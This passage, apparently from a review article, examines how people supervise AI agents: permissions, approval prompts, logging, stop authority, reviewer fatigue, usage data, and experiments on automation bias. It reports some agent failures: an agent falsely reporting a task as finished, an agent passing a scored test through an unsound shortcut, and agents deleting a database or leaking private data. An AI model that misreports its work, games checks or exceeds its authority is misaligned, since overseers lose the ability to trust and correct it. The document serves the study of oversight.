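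Each request for more access causes a delay, and permissions can also be too narrow. Jarmak cites a company whose agents made poor decisions because they could see too little. The suggested remedy is to set read and write permissions separately, so that an agent can read most of what it needs but change very little. Broad read access is also risky because an agent can reveal whatever it reads, as the calendar agent did with the medical appointment.

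Programmers already set limits and revise plans before an agent starts, according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026).

Reversible actions protect against mistakes that nobody notices before the agent acts. Examples include Railway's 48-hour delay and an email service that holds each message for ten minutes. Reversibility requires extra storage and slows completion, and a shop that has promised to erase a customer's data must eventually destroy the spare copy too.

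A third limit is to grant autonomy separately for each type of action. This is meant to prevent the common mistake of trusting an agent with a dangerous job because it has done a harmless one well. For example, hundreds of successful restarts of a service are no evidence that the agent can safely replace passwords. Jarmak suggests keeping a record for each type of action, including proposals that people rejected or corrected, and widening the agent's freedom one step at a time.

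An agent can never earn full autonomy for some actions this way. If it has done something n times without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the 95% confidence level. After 300 restarts without a failure, the rate could still be about 1%. If the shop would accept at most one bad deletion in 10,000, it would need about 30,000 deletions without a failure, which would take 300 years at 100 a year. Jarmak therefore recommends always requiring human approval for irreversible actions with wide effects.

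These records take work to keep, and they no longer apply once the agent's model or instructions change. Approval rates can also mislead. If a reviewer corrects the date range in every database query before approving it, the approval rate is 100%, but the agent would get every date range wrong without supervision.

### Fewer and better approval prompts

Approval prompts are meant to catch a harmful action just before it happens. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined what 21 agent products offered as of April 2026, mainly from public documentation:

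| Mechanism | Products that offer it |
|---|---|
| Limits on which files, tools or networks the agent can use | 16 |
| Approval prompts | 15 |
| Written policies | 14 |
| Labels for how far to trust data or tools | 0 |
| Automatic checks of each action against the user's original request | 0 |

The fourth row includes the kind of labelling that Doshi and colleagues proposed for the calendar agent. Some of the written policies are weaker than they sound because they are only text that the model is supposed to follow.

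The count by Wang and colleagues shows only what companies sell, but they treat the popularity of the first three mechanisms as evidence that human involvement is more reliable than automatic checking. A company might add prompts because they are cheap, or because they make the user responsible for what happens next.

A request to reorganise a program's login code can trigger dozens of permission prompts. Many products offer an "always allow" button, which reduces interruptions but permanently widens what the agent may do. The survey found only two products with any way to narrow permissions again, and none that showed users how far the agent's permissions had widened during a session.

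The prompts often contain little information. Some contain only a request to allow an action, and many show a raw command that a non-programmer could not judge. Previews of file changes are much more informative, but most prompts lack them.

One way to reduce the number of approval prompts is to run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and have it ask only before acting outside the sandbox. Anthropic reported that this cut prompts in its coding agent, Claude Code, by 84%, but that figure doesn't measure how many mistakes people then caught. The method also depends on someone setting the sandbox's limits correctly.

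Another way is to estimate the risk of each action and ask a person to approve only the dangerous ones. In experiments, a research system called RTBAS did this and blocked every targeted attack, with a 2% loss in the agent's usefulness. No product in the survey had adopted it. The experiments tested attacks, so they don't show whether RTBAS would have stopped an unprompted deletion like the one at PocketOS.

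Mitchell and colleagues also suggest grouping related steps so that a person can judge them together. This makes a change easier to understand, but it is unsuitable if an early step is irreversible.

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) lists what a check on a running agent needs: a limit on the agent's authority, a checkpoint that depends on the risk, an independent basis for judgement, and the power to stop the action. The shop's prompt might read only "Delete 412 test accounts?", which gives the programmer no independent basis for an answer. A better prompt would also show, from a database query, that 37 of those accounts have paid for orders, and give the date someone last restored the backup. Someone has to write that query for each kind of dangerous action, which is a good reason to have few kinds.

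Mitchell and colleagues propose adding deliberate friction to important decisions to counter automation bias. The supervisor might record a judgement before seeing the agent's recommendation, or answer a question such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" This takes time, and people may learn to type any answer that lets them continue. In one experiment that Jarmak cites, the most effective kinds of friction were also the least popular, so a company that judges its prompts by user satisfaction may remove the most effective ones.

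### Records people can use, and authority to stop

A complete log can be too long to be useful to a supervisor. Passi and Singh describe a test in which five cooperating agents had to find which two birthplaces of US presidents lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log was 7,230 words long. A supervisor would need about half an hour to read it, far longer than it would take to look up the answer.

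Passi and Singh therefore recommend selective records. An expert doing risky work might see every tool call, while a novice might see a summary and an alert. Whoever selects the information may leave out the decisive step, so Jarmak adds that the full record must remain available. But full records may contain passwords or customers' details, which the company then has to protect.

An agent's own report is a poor substitute for a record of what it did. Jarmak describes an agent that resumed an earlier attempt at a task and found a nearly complete checklist. It ticked off the remaining items and reported that it had finished, although neither attempt had changed any code. A supervisor could have discovered this from the files, but not from the report.

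Good records help only if somebody can act on them. Passi and Singh advise deployers to specify who may halt an agent, cancel its login, demand a rerun or challenge a result before anyone relies on it. This addresses a problem that Carlucci and colleagues identified, the delay in approving a stop. It also leads to some unnecessary stops and half-finished work.

The deployer also has to decide how much work to stop while an agent waits for an answer. If the agent itself keeps working, a refusal may come too late. If every agent in the company stops, one doubtful action holds up a lot of harmless work.

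A stop can also fail technically. Jarmak built a queue to hold certain decisions until a person approved them, but an audit found that some scripts carried on without approval when a component was missing. A team can test for this fault in an isolated copy of the system by removing one component at a time, rejecting an action, and checking whether the system performs it anyway.

### Keeping supervisors able to supervise

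People supervise badly when they are tired, rushed or untrained. Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks, rotation between tasks and shared shifts for long-running work. They also recommend removing output targets that reward quick approval and not letting people approve work that benefits them. These measures take staff time, and the last is especially hard for a small company, where the only person who understands the database may be the one who wants the clean-up finished.

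Staff training should cover an agent's typical errors and how to tell whether a fluent answer is correct. Staff should also regularly do the underlying work without the agent to maintain their skills. If an agent doubles a programmer's output, working without it one day in ten reduces the total by 5%, from 20 units to 19 over ten days. That is a small loss if the practice preserves their skills, but nobody has established how much practice is enough for this kind of work.

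Mitchell and colleagues also propose measuring supervision directly. A deployer could look for reviews that get shorter while approval rates stay the same, or plant errors in the agent's work and count how many the supervisor catches. After several misses, the supervisor would get a break or more training. The planted errors must be harmless even if the supervisor approves them.

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the results to judge staff. People can also learn to satisfy a measure without doing what it was meant to encourage, for instance by leaving a review open while they do something else. Small samples also make the estimates imprecise. A supervisor who catches eight of ten planted errors could have a true catch rate from about 44% to 97%.

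Builders have their own reason to care about tired supervisors, because they may use approvals as a sign of success when they train the next model. If supervisors approve whatever reads smoothly, training could favour confident summaries that are easy to approve, which would weaken supervision further. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a risk rather than an observed effect, and they recommend checking approvals against an independent measure of quality before relying on them.

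### Reporting failures without blame

An organisation can't correct failures that its staff hide. A programmer who expects punishment for approving a bad deletion has a reason to restore the data and tell nobody. Passi and Singh want deployers to decide in advance what counts as an incident and who may demand an independent review. Their own definition includes cases that caused no visible damage, such as an agent using a tool without permission or getting the right answer by an invalid method. They also advise deployers to make access to the relevant logs a condition of adopting an agent, so that investigations don't depend on the vendor's goodwill.

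Neither they nor Jarmak set out a full scheme for reporting without blame. Jarmak comes closest, arguing that a company should hold people responsible only for what they could control. If a named supervisor lacked the information, tools or time to stop an action, the company should either supply them or move the responsibility to someone who has them. Managers can test whether a supervisor is able to stop an action by having the supervisor try to stop a harmless one with an ordinary login.

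Reporting takes time, and written reports may help someone sue the company. A promise not to blame anyone also needs an exception for deliberate harm, and staff will judge the promise by how managers use that exception.

### How strong the support is

Jarmak grades the evidence for each practice. "Strong" evidence is a controlled comparison, or a similarly specific measurement, of the claim itself. "Directional" evidence supports a mechanism or the likely direction of an effect, and "corroborating" evidence consists of cases and practitioners' accounts. These are the results for the practices closest to human supervision:

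| Practice | Strong evidence | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions and separate backups | None | Two practitioners' accounts |
| Making the agent's work cheap to check | Five experiments on accepting wrong AI advice | Three directional sources |
| Friction at the moment of approval | An experiment with 199 people | A study of 20 programmers |
| Sending people only the cases that a monitor flags | A test of monitors for hidden misbehaviour | None |
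| Autonomy by type of action | A study of programmers using agents | One practitioner's article |
| Checking that a human approval gate works | None | An untested framework and a review of 41 policies |
| Matching responsibility to control | None | A conceptual paper and interviews with 103 drivers |

Even the strong evidence often supports the recommendations only indirectly. The study behind the recommendation to set autonomy by type of action found that people were reluctant to use more automation when they did not understand an agent's behaviour. It did not test whether widening autonomy step by step prevents failures. The practitioner's article suggests widening autonomy once people approve about 95% of proposals unchanged, but reports no measurement to support that figure.

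One of the two accounts cited for narrow permissions is apparently of the PocketOS deletion. Jarmak repeats the claim that the backups were unrecoverable, although Railway restored the data.

The grades are one person's judgement, and no outside reader has checked them. Jarmak re-examined 12 of them and lowered six. Jarmak also ranked 52 practices by how serious it would be to neglect them, and found essentially no correlation (−0.004) between that ranking and the presence of strong evidence.

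Limited evidence is less of a problem for some practices than for others. A team can find out in minutes whether an agent's login can delete a backup, and it doesn't need a trial to know that a login without that power is safer. But a team can't tell by inspecting the software whether a person who approves an agent's actions will catch mistakes, because that depends on the person's workload and skill and on what the approval prompt shows. Human approval is therefore the practice that most needs testing, and Jarmak found no strong evidence for the proposed way of checking it.

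### What the law asks of human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of systems that the Act classes as high-risk. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise the Act, supervisors must be able to intervene, watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, interpret a system's output, and disregard, override or reverse it. An agent that screens job applicants would probably fall under these rules, but one that tidies a shop's database probably would not.

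These duties describe abilities that a supervisor should have, but Mitchell and colleagues object that such rules leave largely open whether anyone could exercise those abilities at each decision an agent presents. Ben Green's 2022 review, which is included in Jarmak's table, gives this objection some support. It compared 41 government policies on human oversight of algorithms with research on how people use computers, and concluded that people generally could not perform the functions the policies gave them. But those policies predate today's agents, and a programmer who can run tests on a proposed change has better means of checking than an official who sees only a risk score. Jarmak concludes that an organisation should have to show that its supervisors can do the job before it relies on them.

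### When friction is worth its cost

Passi and Singh recognise that if users must review every action, an agent loses much of its value. Friction that helps supervision takes away some of the time the agent was supposed to save. A simple calculation can help a deployer decide where to accept that cost. An approval prompt is worth showing if

p × d × L > c,

where p is the chance that the action is harmful, d is the chance that the supervisor catches it, L is the loss if nobody does, and c is the cost of the supervisor's time.

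In the invented example of the two online shops, the agent's deletion list is wrong 2% of the time, a permanent loss costs £10,000, and Shop A's reviewer catches 70% of wrong lists. Assuming for now that there is no usable backup, a prompt for review before deletion prevents an average loss of 0.02 × 0.7 × £10,000 = £140 per list, which easily justifies a few minutes' work. But if reading a folder does £100 of harm once in 10,000 times, a prompt before each read prevents an average loss of less than a penny.

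The two prompts also affect each other. If dozens of trivial requests lead shop A's reviewer to catch only 5% of wrong lists, as shop B's does, the value of the deletion prompt falls from £140 to £10. Removing the trivial prompts would then both save time and improve safety, so the tension between friction and value is smaller than it first appears.

Backups reduce the value of the prompt. If shop A can restore 95% of wrong deletions, the average loss from one falls to £500 and the prompt prevents only £7 of loss. The prompt may still be worth showing, but the shop no longer depends on it. This favours first narrowing agents' permissions and making their actions reversible, then using human attention for the risks that remain.

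Approval prompts become less valuable as agents improve, because the probability of a mistake falls. Passi and Singh also expect people to become complacent about an agent that is nearly always right. Mitchell and colleagues reject the idea that better alignment will make human oversight obsolete, partly because an agent that serves people with conflicting needs will sometimes fail one of them. That is a reason to keep some supervision, but it doesn't determine how much. For rare and irreversible actions, a deployer will seldom have enough cases to estimate the probability of a mistake, and may have to require approval because the possible loss is too large to risk.

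## How people supervise agents at work

Most of the recommended practices assume that someone will look closely at an agent's work. Researchers have begun to check whether people do, by spending time in workplaces, questioning programmers and analysing usage records. Nearly all the evidence comes from programming, one of the first fields to use agents widely.

### The right number by the wrong method

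Passi and Singh did fieldwork in a computational biology lab that tests how well agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, do ordinary research tasks. The lab's team writes a task and a rule for scoring it, then runs agents on it under fixed conditions. Nobody watches the agents continuously while they work, but the team examines their outputs and logs afterward.

One task used video of fruit flies near a small light that turned on and off. Tracking software estimated each fly's forward speed in every frame, and the agent had to compare the speeds with the light on and off. The laboratory normally averages each fly's speeds first and then averages those figures across the group. The agent's results passed because they fell within the tolerance the team had set.

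When the team reviewed the agent's steps, they found that it had used one fly with a lot of labelled data to stand for the whole group, instead of calculating an average for each fly. By chance, that fly's speeds were close to the group's average. Suppose five flies slow down by 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 millimetres per second when the light comes on. The average is 3, so using only the third fly would give the right answer, but using only the fifth would not. A reviewer who checks only the final number therefore can't tell whether the agent used a sound method or happened to pick a representative fly. The shortcut also discards the variation between flies, which a biologist needs to judge whether the light had any effect.

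In another task, the agent had to label whether a leg was on the ground or swinging at each moment of a fly's walk. The lead researcher checked the labels with a plot of the left and right front legs, which should alternate. Large errors are easy to see in this plot, but small ones may not be. Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one frame. The code then runs without an error, and the plot still looks plausible.

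From this work and earlier research, Passi and Singh set out four conditions for effective oversight:

- Knowledge: the user understands what the agent can do, how it tends to fail and which parts of the task need attention.
- Observation: the user can see and interpret the agent's intermediate steps and assumptions as well as its result.
- Control: the user can direct the work, for example by limiting the agent's tools or forbidding an approach.
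- Intervention: the user can pause, correct or undo the work before errors build up.

The laboratory's team caught the one-fly shortcut because they knew the proper method and had a record of the agent's steps. A biologist who received only the output file would have had no reason to step in.

The team debated how much of the method to include in an agent's instructions. Detailed instructions make an agent less likely to take a bad shortcut, but the project's supervisor worried that they could "smuggle a solution" into the test. Ordinary users have a similar problem, because spelling out every step means doing much of the job themselves.

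Passi and Singh do not report how many runs they studied or how often agents took such shortcuts. The laboratory also exists partly to find faults in agents, so its staff probably look harder for them than people who just want a result. The four conditions sensibly describe what a supervisor needs, but nobody has measured whether workplaces that meet them have fewer failures.

### Effort before and after the agent runs

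For the June 2026 study *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Passi and two Microsoft colleagues interviewed 17 experienced programmers for an hour each in July and August 2025. Twelve of the 17 also worked at Microsoft. The programmers described four kinds of oversight: setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, watching it run, and reviewing its work afterwards.

Some people put a lot of effort into the first two. One kept a list of things the agent must never delete, and another wrote the central piece of code when the agent's plan repeatedly failed to address the problem. Many split large jobs into small pieces that they could test separately. Others kept the agent's default settings.

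The programmers rarely watched an agent as it ran. Most never chose to read its running account of its reasoning, and those who looked at it usually skimmed. They noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as a run that took unusually long. The researchers suggest that watching seemed unnecessary on small tasks because the agent soon finished and the programmer could inspect the result.

Reviewing the result was hard because the programmers had not written the code. Each correction also meant another full review, since the agent might have changed something else while fixing the first problem. The programmers relied on four shortcuts:

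| Shortcut | What it could miss |
|---|---|
| Treating the agent's plan as a record of what it did | Steps that departed from the plan |
| Treating passed tests as proof that the code is correct | Anything the tests do not cover |
| Skimming outputs and summaries for signs of trouble | Errors that look plausible |
| Trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects | Errors that only an expert would recognise |

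The second shortcut, testing the output, would have missed the problem with the one-fly result, which passed such a test. One programmer gave the same request to two agents and trusted the answer more if they agreed, which helps only if the agents make different mistakes.

How carefully people reviewed code also depended on its purpose. One programmer read and approved every line that colleagues would rely on, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. The researchers regard these shortcuts as necessary because people had too much to check. This is plausible, but the interviews cannot show how many errors people miss by taking each shortcut. The participants were also heavy users at well-funded companies who mostly gave agents small tasks, so people who supervise longer runs may behave differently.

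In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) observed 19 experienced programmers over video calls for about 40 minutes each, instead of relying only on their memories. The programmers used their usual agents on their own projects while thinking aloud, then drew diagrams of how they supervised the agents. The researchers identified seven stages of supervision: planning, monitoring, waiting, reviewing, teaching the agent, fixing things by hand, and updating instructions for later use. They then used these stages to analyze discussions on Reddit. Programmers there managed the work of supervision by concentrating on planning, handing some of the supervision to other agents, and turning repeated corrections into standing instructions.

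Observing programmers avoids relying on their memory, but they probably pay more attention when a researcher is watching. Tasks that fit into 40 minutes also leave out the long runs in which attention is most likely to fade. The study describes how programmers organise supervision but doesn't measure how many of an agent's mistakes they catch.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) mainly studied how programmers respond when an agent asks for permission. They interviewed 18 people between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115. Participants mostly understood agents through what they could see, such as logs and changes to files, and were less sure what happened to their data. They said their scrutiny varied with trust, time pressure, the importance of the task and the consequences of the action. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue,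 so software should not treat it as a lasting preference.

### Careful about code, less careful about actions

A programmer can review all of an agent's code and still miss harm that the agent does while writing it. PocketOS lost its database when an agent sent a command directly to the company's hosting provider, which a review of finished code would not have caught. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked the same programmers about checking both an agent's code and its actions.

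The researchers recruited people in August and September 2026 through social media posts and referrals, mainly on LinkedIn, and through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Participants could receive $6. Of 583 submissions, they removed 122 that were incomplete, duplicated, openly written by bots or otherwise unsuitable. They removed another 251, all from the social media group, because people had finished the survey in under 13 minutes when it was designed to take 20 to 30. A manual review removed seven more, including one with an answer that began "A strong survey response would be:". This left 203 people, 124 from social media and referrals and 79 from Prolific.

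The researchers therefore discarded about 65% of the submissions, which probably removed some genuine answers and may have left some fake ones. The main results went in the same direction in both groups, so it is less likely that the time limit caused them.

The survey asked how often people approved seven types of agent action without close review. The table gives the share who often did so for at least one type:

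| Group | Share | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Carefully reviewed most or all generated code | 61% | 64 of 105 |
| Reviewed generated code less carefully | 67% | 65 of 97 |
| Knew of a security or privacy incident or concerning practice | 70% | 103 of 147 |
| Reported no incident or concerning practice | 43% | 20 of 46 |

The first two rows show that many people who check code carefully do not check actions as carefully, but the two habits may still be related. The odds of often approving actions without close review were 0.77 times as high among careful code reviewers as among others (95% confidence interval 0.41 to 1.42), so careful reviewers might be considerably better at checking actions, or somewhat worse.

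The criterion "at least one of seven types" is also easy to meet. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Quick approval can be sensible when an action is familiar and harmless, and Wu and colleagues treat it as a habit rather than a mistake.

People who inspected line-by-line comparisons of old and new code were less likely to approve four of the more dangerous types of action, including destructive commands, without close review. Only 20% of respondents logged or audited what their agents did, so most had no routine way to find a harmful action later.

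More surprisingly, the odds of often approving without close review were about three times as high for people who knew of incidents as for people who reported none. The odds were still 2.76 times as high after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, and for how they were recruited.

The survey questioned people only once, so it cannot show whether hearing about an incident makes them careless. People who approve actions freely may be more likely to experience an incident, in which case the habit came first. People who know the risks may also rely on watching the agent and intervening when necessary; 57% of all respondents said they watch the agent. Still, the survey gives managers a reason to doubt that telling staff about past incidents will make them check approval prompts more carefully.

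The 65 respondents who worked on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm showed a similar pattern, reporting more approval without close review for six of the seven types. This fits poorly with what participants told Salerno and colleagues, that they scrutinized actions more closely when the consequences were greater. People may describe the rule they think they follow, or they may judge each action's consequences separately and regard most actions as safe, even in a hospital's software.

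Wu and colleagues also compared how much freedom programmers gave agents in 11 kinds of work, such as testing and planning. Differences between programmers accounted for 27.6% of the variation, and differences between kinds of work for only 2.1%. Programmers who gave agents more freedom did not compensate with extra safeguards. An agent's freedom at a company may therefore depend more on who is using it than on how dangerous the work is.

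Although 83% said agents had reduced their workload, 63% found at least five of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding. Half agreed that they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

### Two readings of Anthropic's usage records

Surveys depend on people knowing and admitting what they do, while usage records show some of their behaviour directly. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with Claude Code and other agents built on the company's models. Among people who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with full automatic approval, in which the agent acts without asking. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

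Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

People may become complacent and stop checking the agent's actions after it has worked well for weeks, as research on automation bias would predict. Anthropic favors the explanation that people change how they supervise as they gain experience. Beginners check each step, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The increase in interruptions supports this explanation, because people who had stopped paying attention would probably interrupt less.

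But the interruption rate is a poor measure of vigilance. Suppose a beginner interrupts 5% of turns and an experienced user interrupts 9%, but the beginner's turns contain five actions each and the experienced user's contain ten. The beginner would then interrupt once per 100 actions and the experienced user 0.9 times, which is slightly less often. A beginner can also stop an agent by refusing an approval prompt. Someone who turns the prompts off has to interrupt instead, so interruptions could rise even if the person stopped the agent no more often.

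The most common reason for interrupting an agent, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other people interrupted because they had received enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. Some corrections may have prevented harm, but the categories do not show how many.

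Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, and that the default settings pushed beginners towards approving each step. The most experienced users may also have been different from the start. The comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it on 18 February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day.

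Both readings may be partly right, even for the same person. A programmer can watch closely for wasted time and misunderstood instructions but miss a dangerous command. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% said they commonly intervened because the agent misunderstood the task or went in the wrong direction, compared with 34% for a risky or destructive command. This suggests that much of people's attention goes to getting the task right, though it doesn't prove that they overlook risky commands, since those are probably rarer.

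Anthropic examined individual tool calls by other companies' agents and found some human involvement in 87% of calls for the simplest tasks and 67% for highly complex ones. A language model classified the calls and sometimes identified a human who was not there, so the true figures are probably lower. Human involvement is lower for complex tasks because checking each step becomes less practical as a task gets longer.

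Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Anthropic takes the approval rate as a sign that many people click without reading. That is likely, and its own experiment with planted commands supports it. But the rate alone does not prove it, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. A plan also gives people more to disagree with than a single command does.

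The company published these figures to defend a change to its product. From 14 August, new sessions on several subscription plans used an automated check instead of asking about each action, unless the customer had chosen another setting. The February rates therefore reflect supervision under a default that many of these people no longer have.

Anthropic also compared harm under the two arrangements, using sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of these flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database.

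These come closest of all the usage records to connecting a form of supervision with harm, but the comparison has serious weaknesses. People chose which arrangement to use, so the two groups may have done different work, and a language model graded the harm. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions. Suppose the safety systems flagged 10 of every 1,000 manual sessions and 40 of every 1,000 automated ones. Serious harm would then occur in 0.63 of every 1,000 manual sessions and 0.96 of every 1,000 automated ones, reversing the result. Anthropic would need to publish the flagging rates to rule this out.

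### Twice the output with less human review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a medium-sized software company that cut back on close human review. The company does not seem to have had more bad changes as a result, though more would be expected if close review were essential. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling output with AI within a year, measured by the number of pull requests, which are proposed changes that colleagues can review before the code goes into use.

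The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 programmers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average number per active programmer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. To estimate how much of this rise came from AI, they compared the change in each programmer's output after adopting AI with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by a factor of about 1.5. The rest of the increase occurred among all the programmers at once, so the researchers could not determine its cause.

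Review changed a great deal over the same period:

| Measure | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers rose by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Yet the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and programmers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-written change.

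This is evidence that human reviewers' comments were not the main protection against changes that quickly go wrong. If they had been, cutting them by almost half should have produced more reversals. The automated reviews may have caught the same faults, or the comments may have been mostly about style and design.

Reversals are a poor measure of safety, though. A reversal occurs only if somebody notices a problem, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo that change. Programmers often write a further fix instead. At the level of AI use in April 2026, the number of bug fixes per programmer was 2.6 times what it had been before, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. He and colleagues could not tell whether the extra fixes addressed old faults or new ones. They also warn that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that becomes harder to maintain.

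The share of reversals would not have changed if an agent at this company had deleted a customer's data or copied a password into an email, because neither action involves a pull request. Reversing a change also doesn't recover information that has already leaked.

The number of harmful changes can grow even if their share stays the same. If 1% of changes are harmful, a company that goes from 1,000 changes a month to 3,000 increases its harmful changes from 10 to 30. The larger number may be acceptable if the extra work is valuable, but the added features do not reduce the harm to customers who lose data.

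The company was an unusually favourable setting, with unlimited AI budgets and many new projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) provides a wider check with pull requests from 224 organisations with AI projects. By June 2026, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early 2024 level on changes that used AI, and to 46% on the others. Pull requests that used AI were also less likely to get a human review, typically by 8.1 percentage points.

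He and colleagues found no such gap when they compared AI-written and other changes by the same programmer in the same month. One possible explanation is that people who use AI heavily receive less review on all their work. Another is that the wider study misclassified some changes, because it could identify AI use only when the AI left traces. In both studies, reviewers' attention declined even for work not identified as AI-written, which suggests that the growing volume of code affects how people review everything.

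### Why these studies cannot show that supervision works

The studies broadly show that people give more attention to plans and finished code than to the actions in between. Findings differ on how much people watch agents at work. The programmers interviewed in 2025 rarely did, but most of those surveyed in 2026 said they watched and intervened. Agents were running for longer by then, which gives people more to watch. The two studies may also have measured different kinds of watching, since glancing at a screen for signs of trouble takes much less effort than reading an agent's reasoning.

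To show that a practice prevents harm, researchers would have to count harm in similar work with and without it. The interviews and observations included no such count or comparison, and the survey recorded habits but not their results. He and colleagues had years of records, but they could not isolate the effect of any one change because human review declined while automated review expanded and the models improved.

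Usage records also don't show what an agent would have done if a person hadn't interrupted it. It might have deleted a database, or corrected its own mistake. The programmers who supervise most closely may also have the riskiest work, which would make close supervision look harmful even if it helped. A company could avoid this problem by randomly choosing half its teams to receive a preview of every deletion, then counting the wrong deletions in each half.

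## Experiments on people who supervise automation

Experiments can provide a comparison that workplace records lack. Because researchers decide when the automation will go wrong, they can count how many of its errors people catch. They can also randomly assign people to work with or without a safeguard. Most of these experiments involve doctors, pilots or students who receive advice, rather than programmers who approve an agent's actions. But they still test an assumption behind most human oversight, that adding a person makes a system safer.

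### Watching automation that rarely fails

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports an experiment in which 40 people operated a flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic monitor looked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. The monitor's reliability stayed constant at a high or low level for some people and switched between the two every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people whose monitor had constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures than people whose monitor's reliability varied.

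When people had nothing to do except watch, they caught failures very efficiently, whether or not the monitor's reliability changed. Competition for attention therefore seems to have caused much of the problem. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) also found that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one. A programmer who answers approval prompts while writing other code is in much the same position. Setting aside time for supervision should help, but these sessions lasted only half an hour, about as long as Bainbridge thought a person could keep watching.

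People also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. In a 2005 experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched cluttered images for a particular kind of object. They missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. As an agent improves, its reviewer may therefore catch a smaller share of its mistakes. The total number missed can still fall. At these rates, people would miss 3.5 targets per 100 images when targets are common and 0.3 when they are rare.

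### Doctors who received wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do and how to evaluate their output. In mid-2025, each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of the doctors consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician.

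Doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Three of the six recommendations were sound in both groups. If both groups did equally well on those, the flawed advice lowered scores on the other three by about 28 points.

An error rate of one half is much higher than doctors would normally encounter. If one recommendation in 20 were wrong and doctors followed it just as readily, the average loss would be only 1.4 points, though the harm to the patients affected would be the same. The trial also had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether wrong advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises another simulated study, in which wrong recommendations reduced the accuracy of 223 health professionals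 to significantly below their unaided level. This suggests that wrong advice is worse than none.

Experience offers some protection against wrong suggestions from automation. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists were right 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong.

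In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied errors that an AI system made itself, rather than errors planted by researchers. Forty-six doctors each answered 16 questions about skin disease, then saw the system's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 of their own wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

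Doctors were more likely to accept wrong advice when a source seemed to support it. When a doctor was right and the system was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of the sources seemed to support the system, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. These numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not randomly assign the supporting sources, so the questions that had them may have been harder. Still, the result is a reason for caution about prompts that include evidence the agent has chosen. For example, a log extract that seems to show that 412 accounts are unused could make a person more likely to approve a bad deletion.

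In a trial with real patients, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes that doctors wrote with and without a chatbot's help. A classification program could barely tell the two sets apart. This is good evidence that the doctors did not copy the chatbot's output wholesale, but a doctor could still adopt an occasional wrong diagnosis without changing the notes' general character.

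### When the pair does worse than one of them alone

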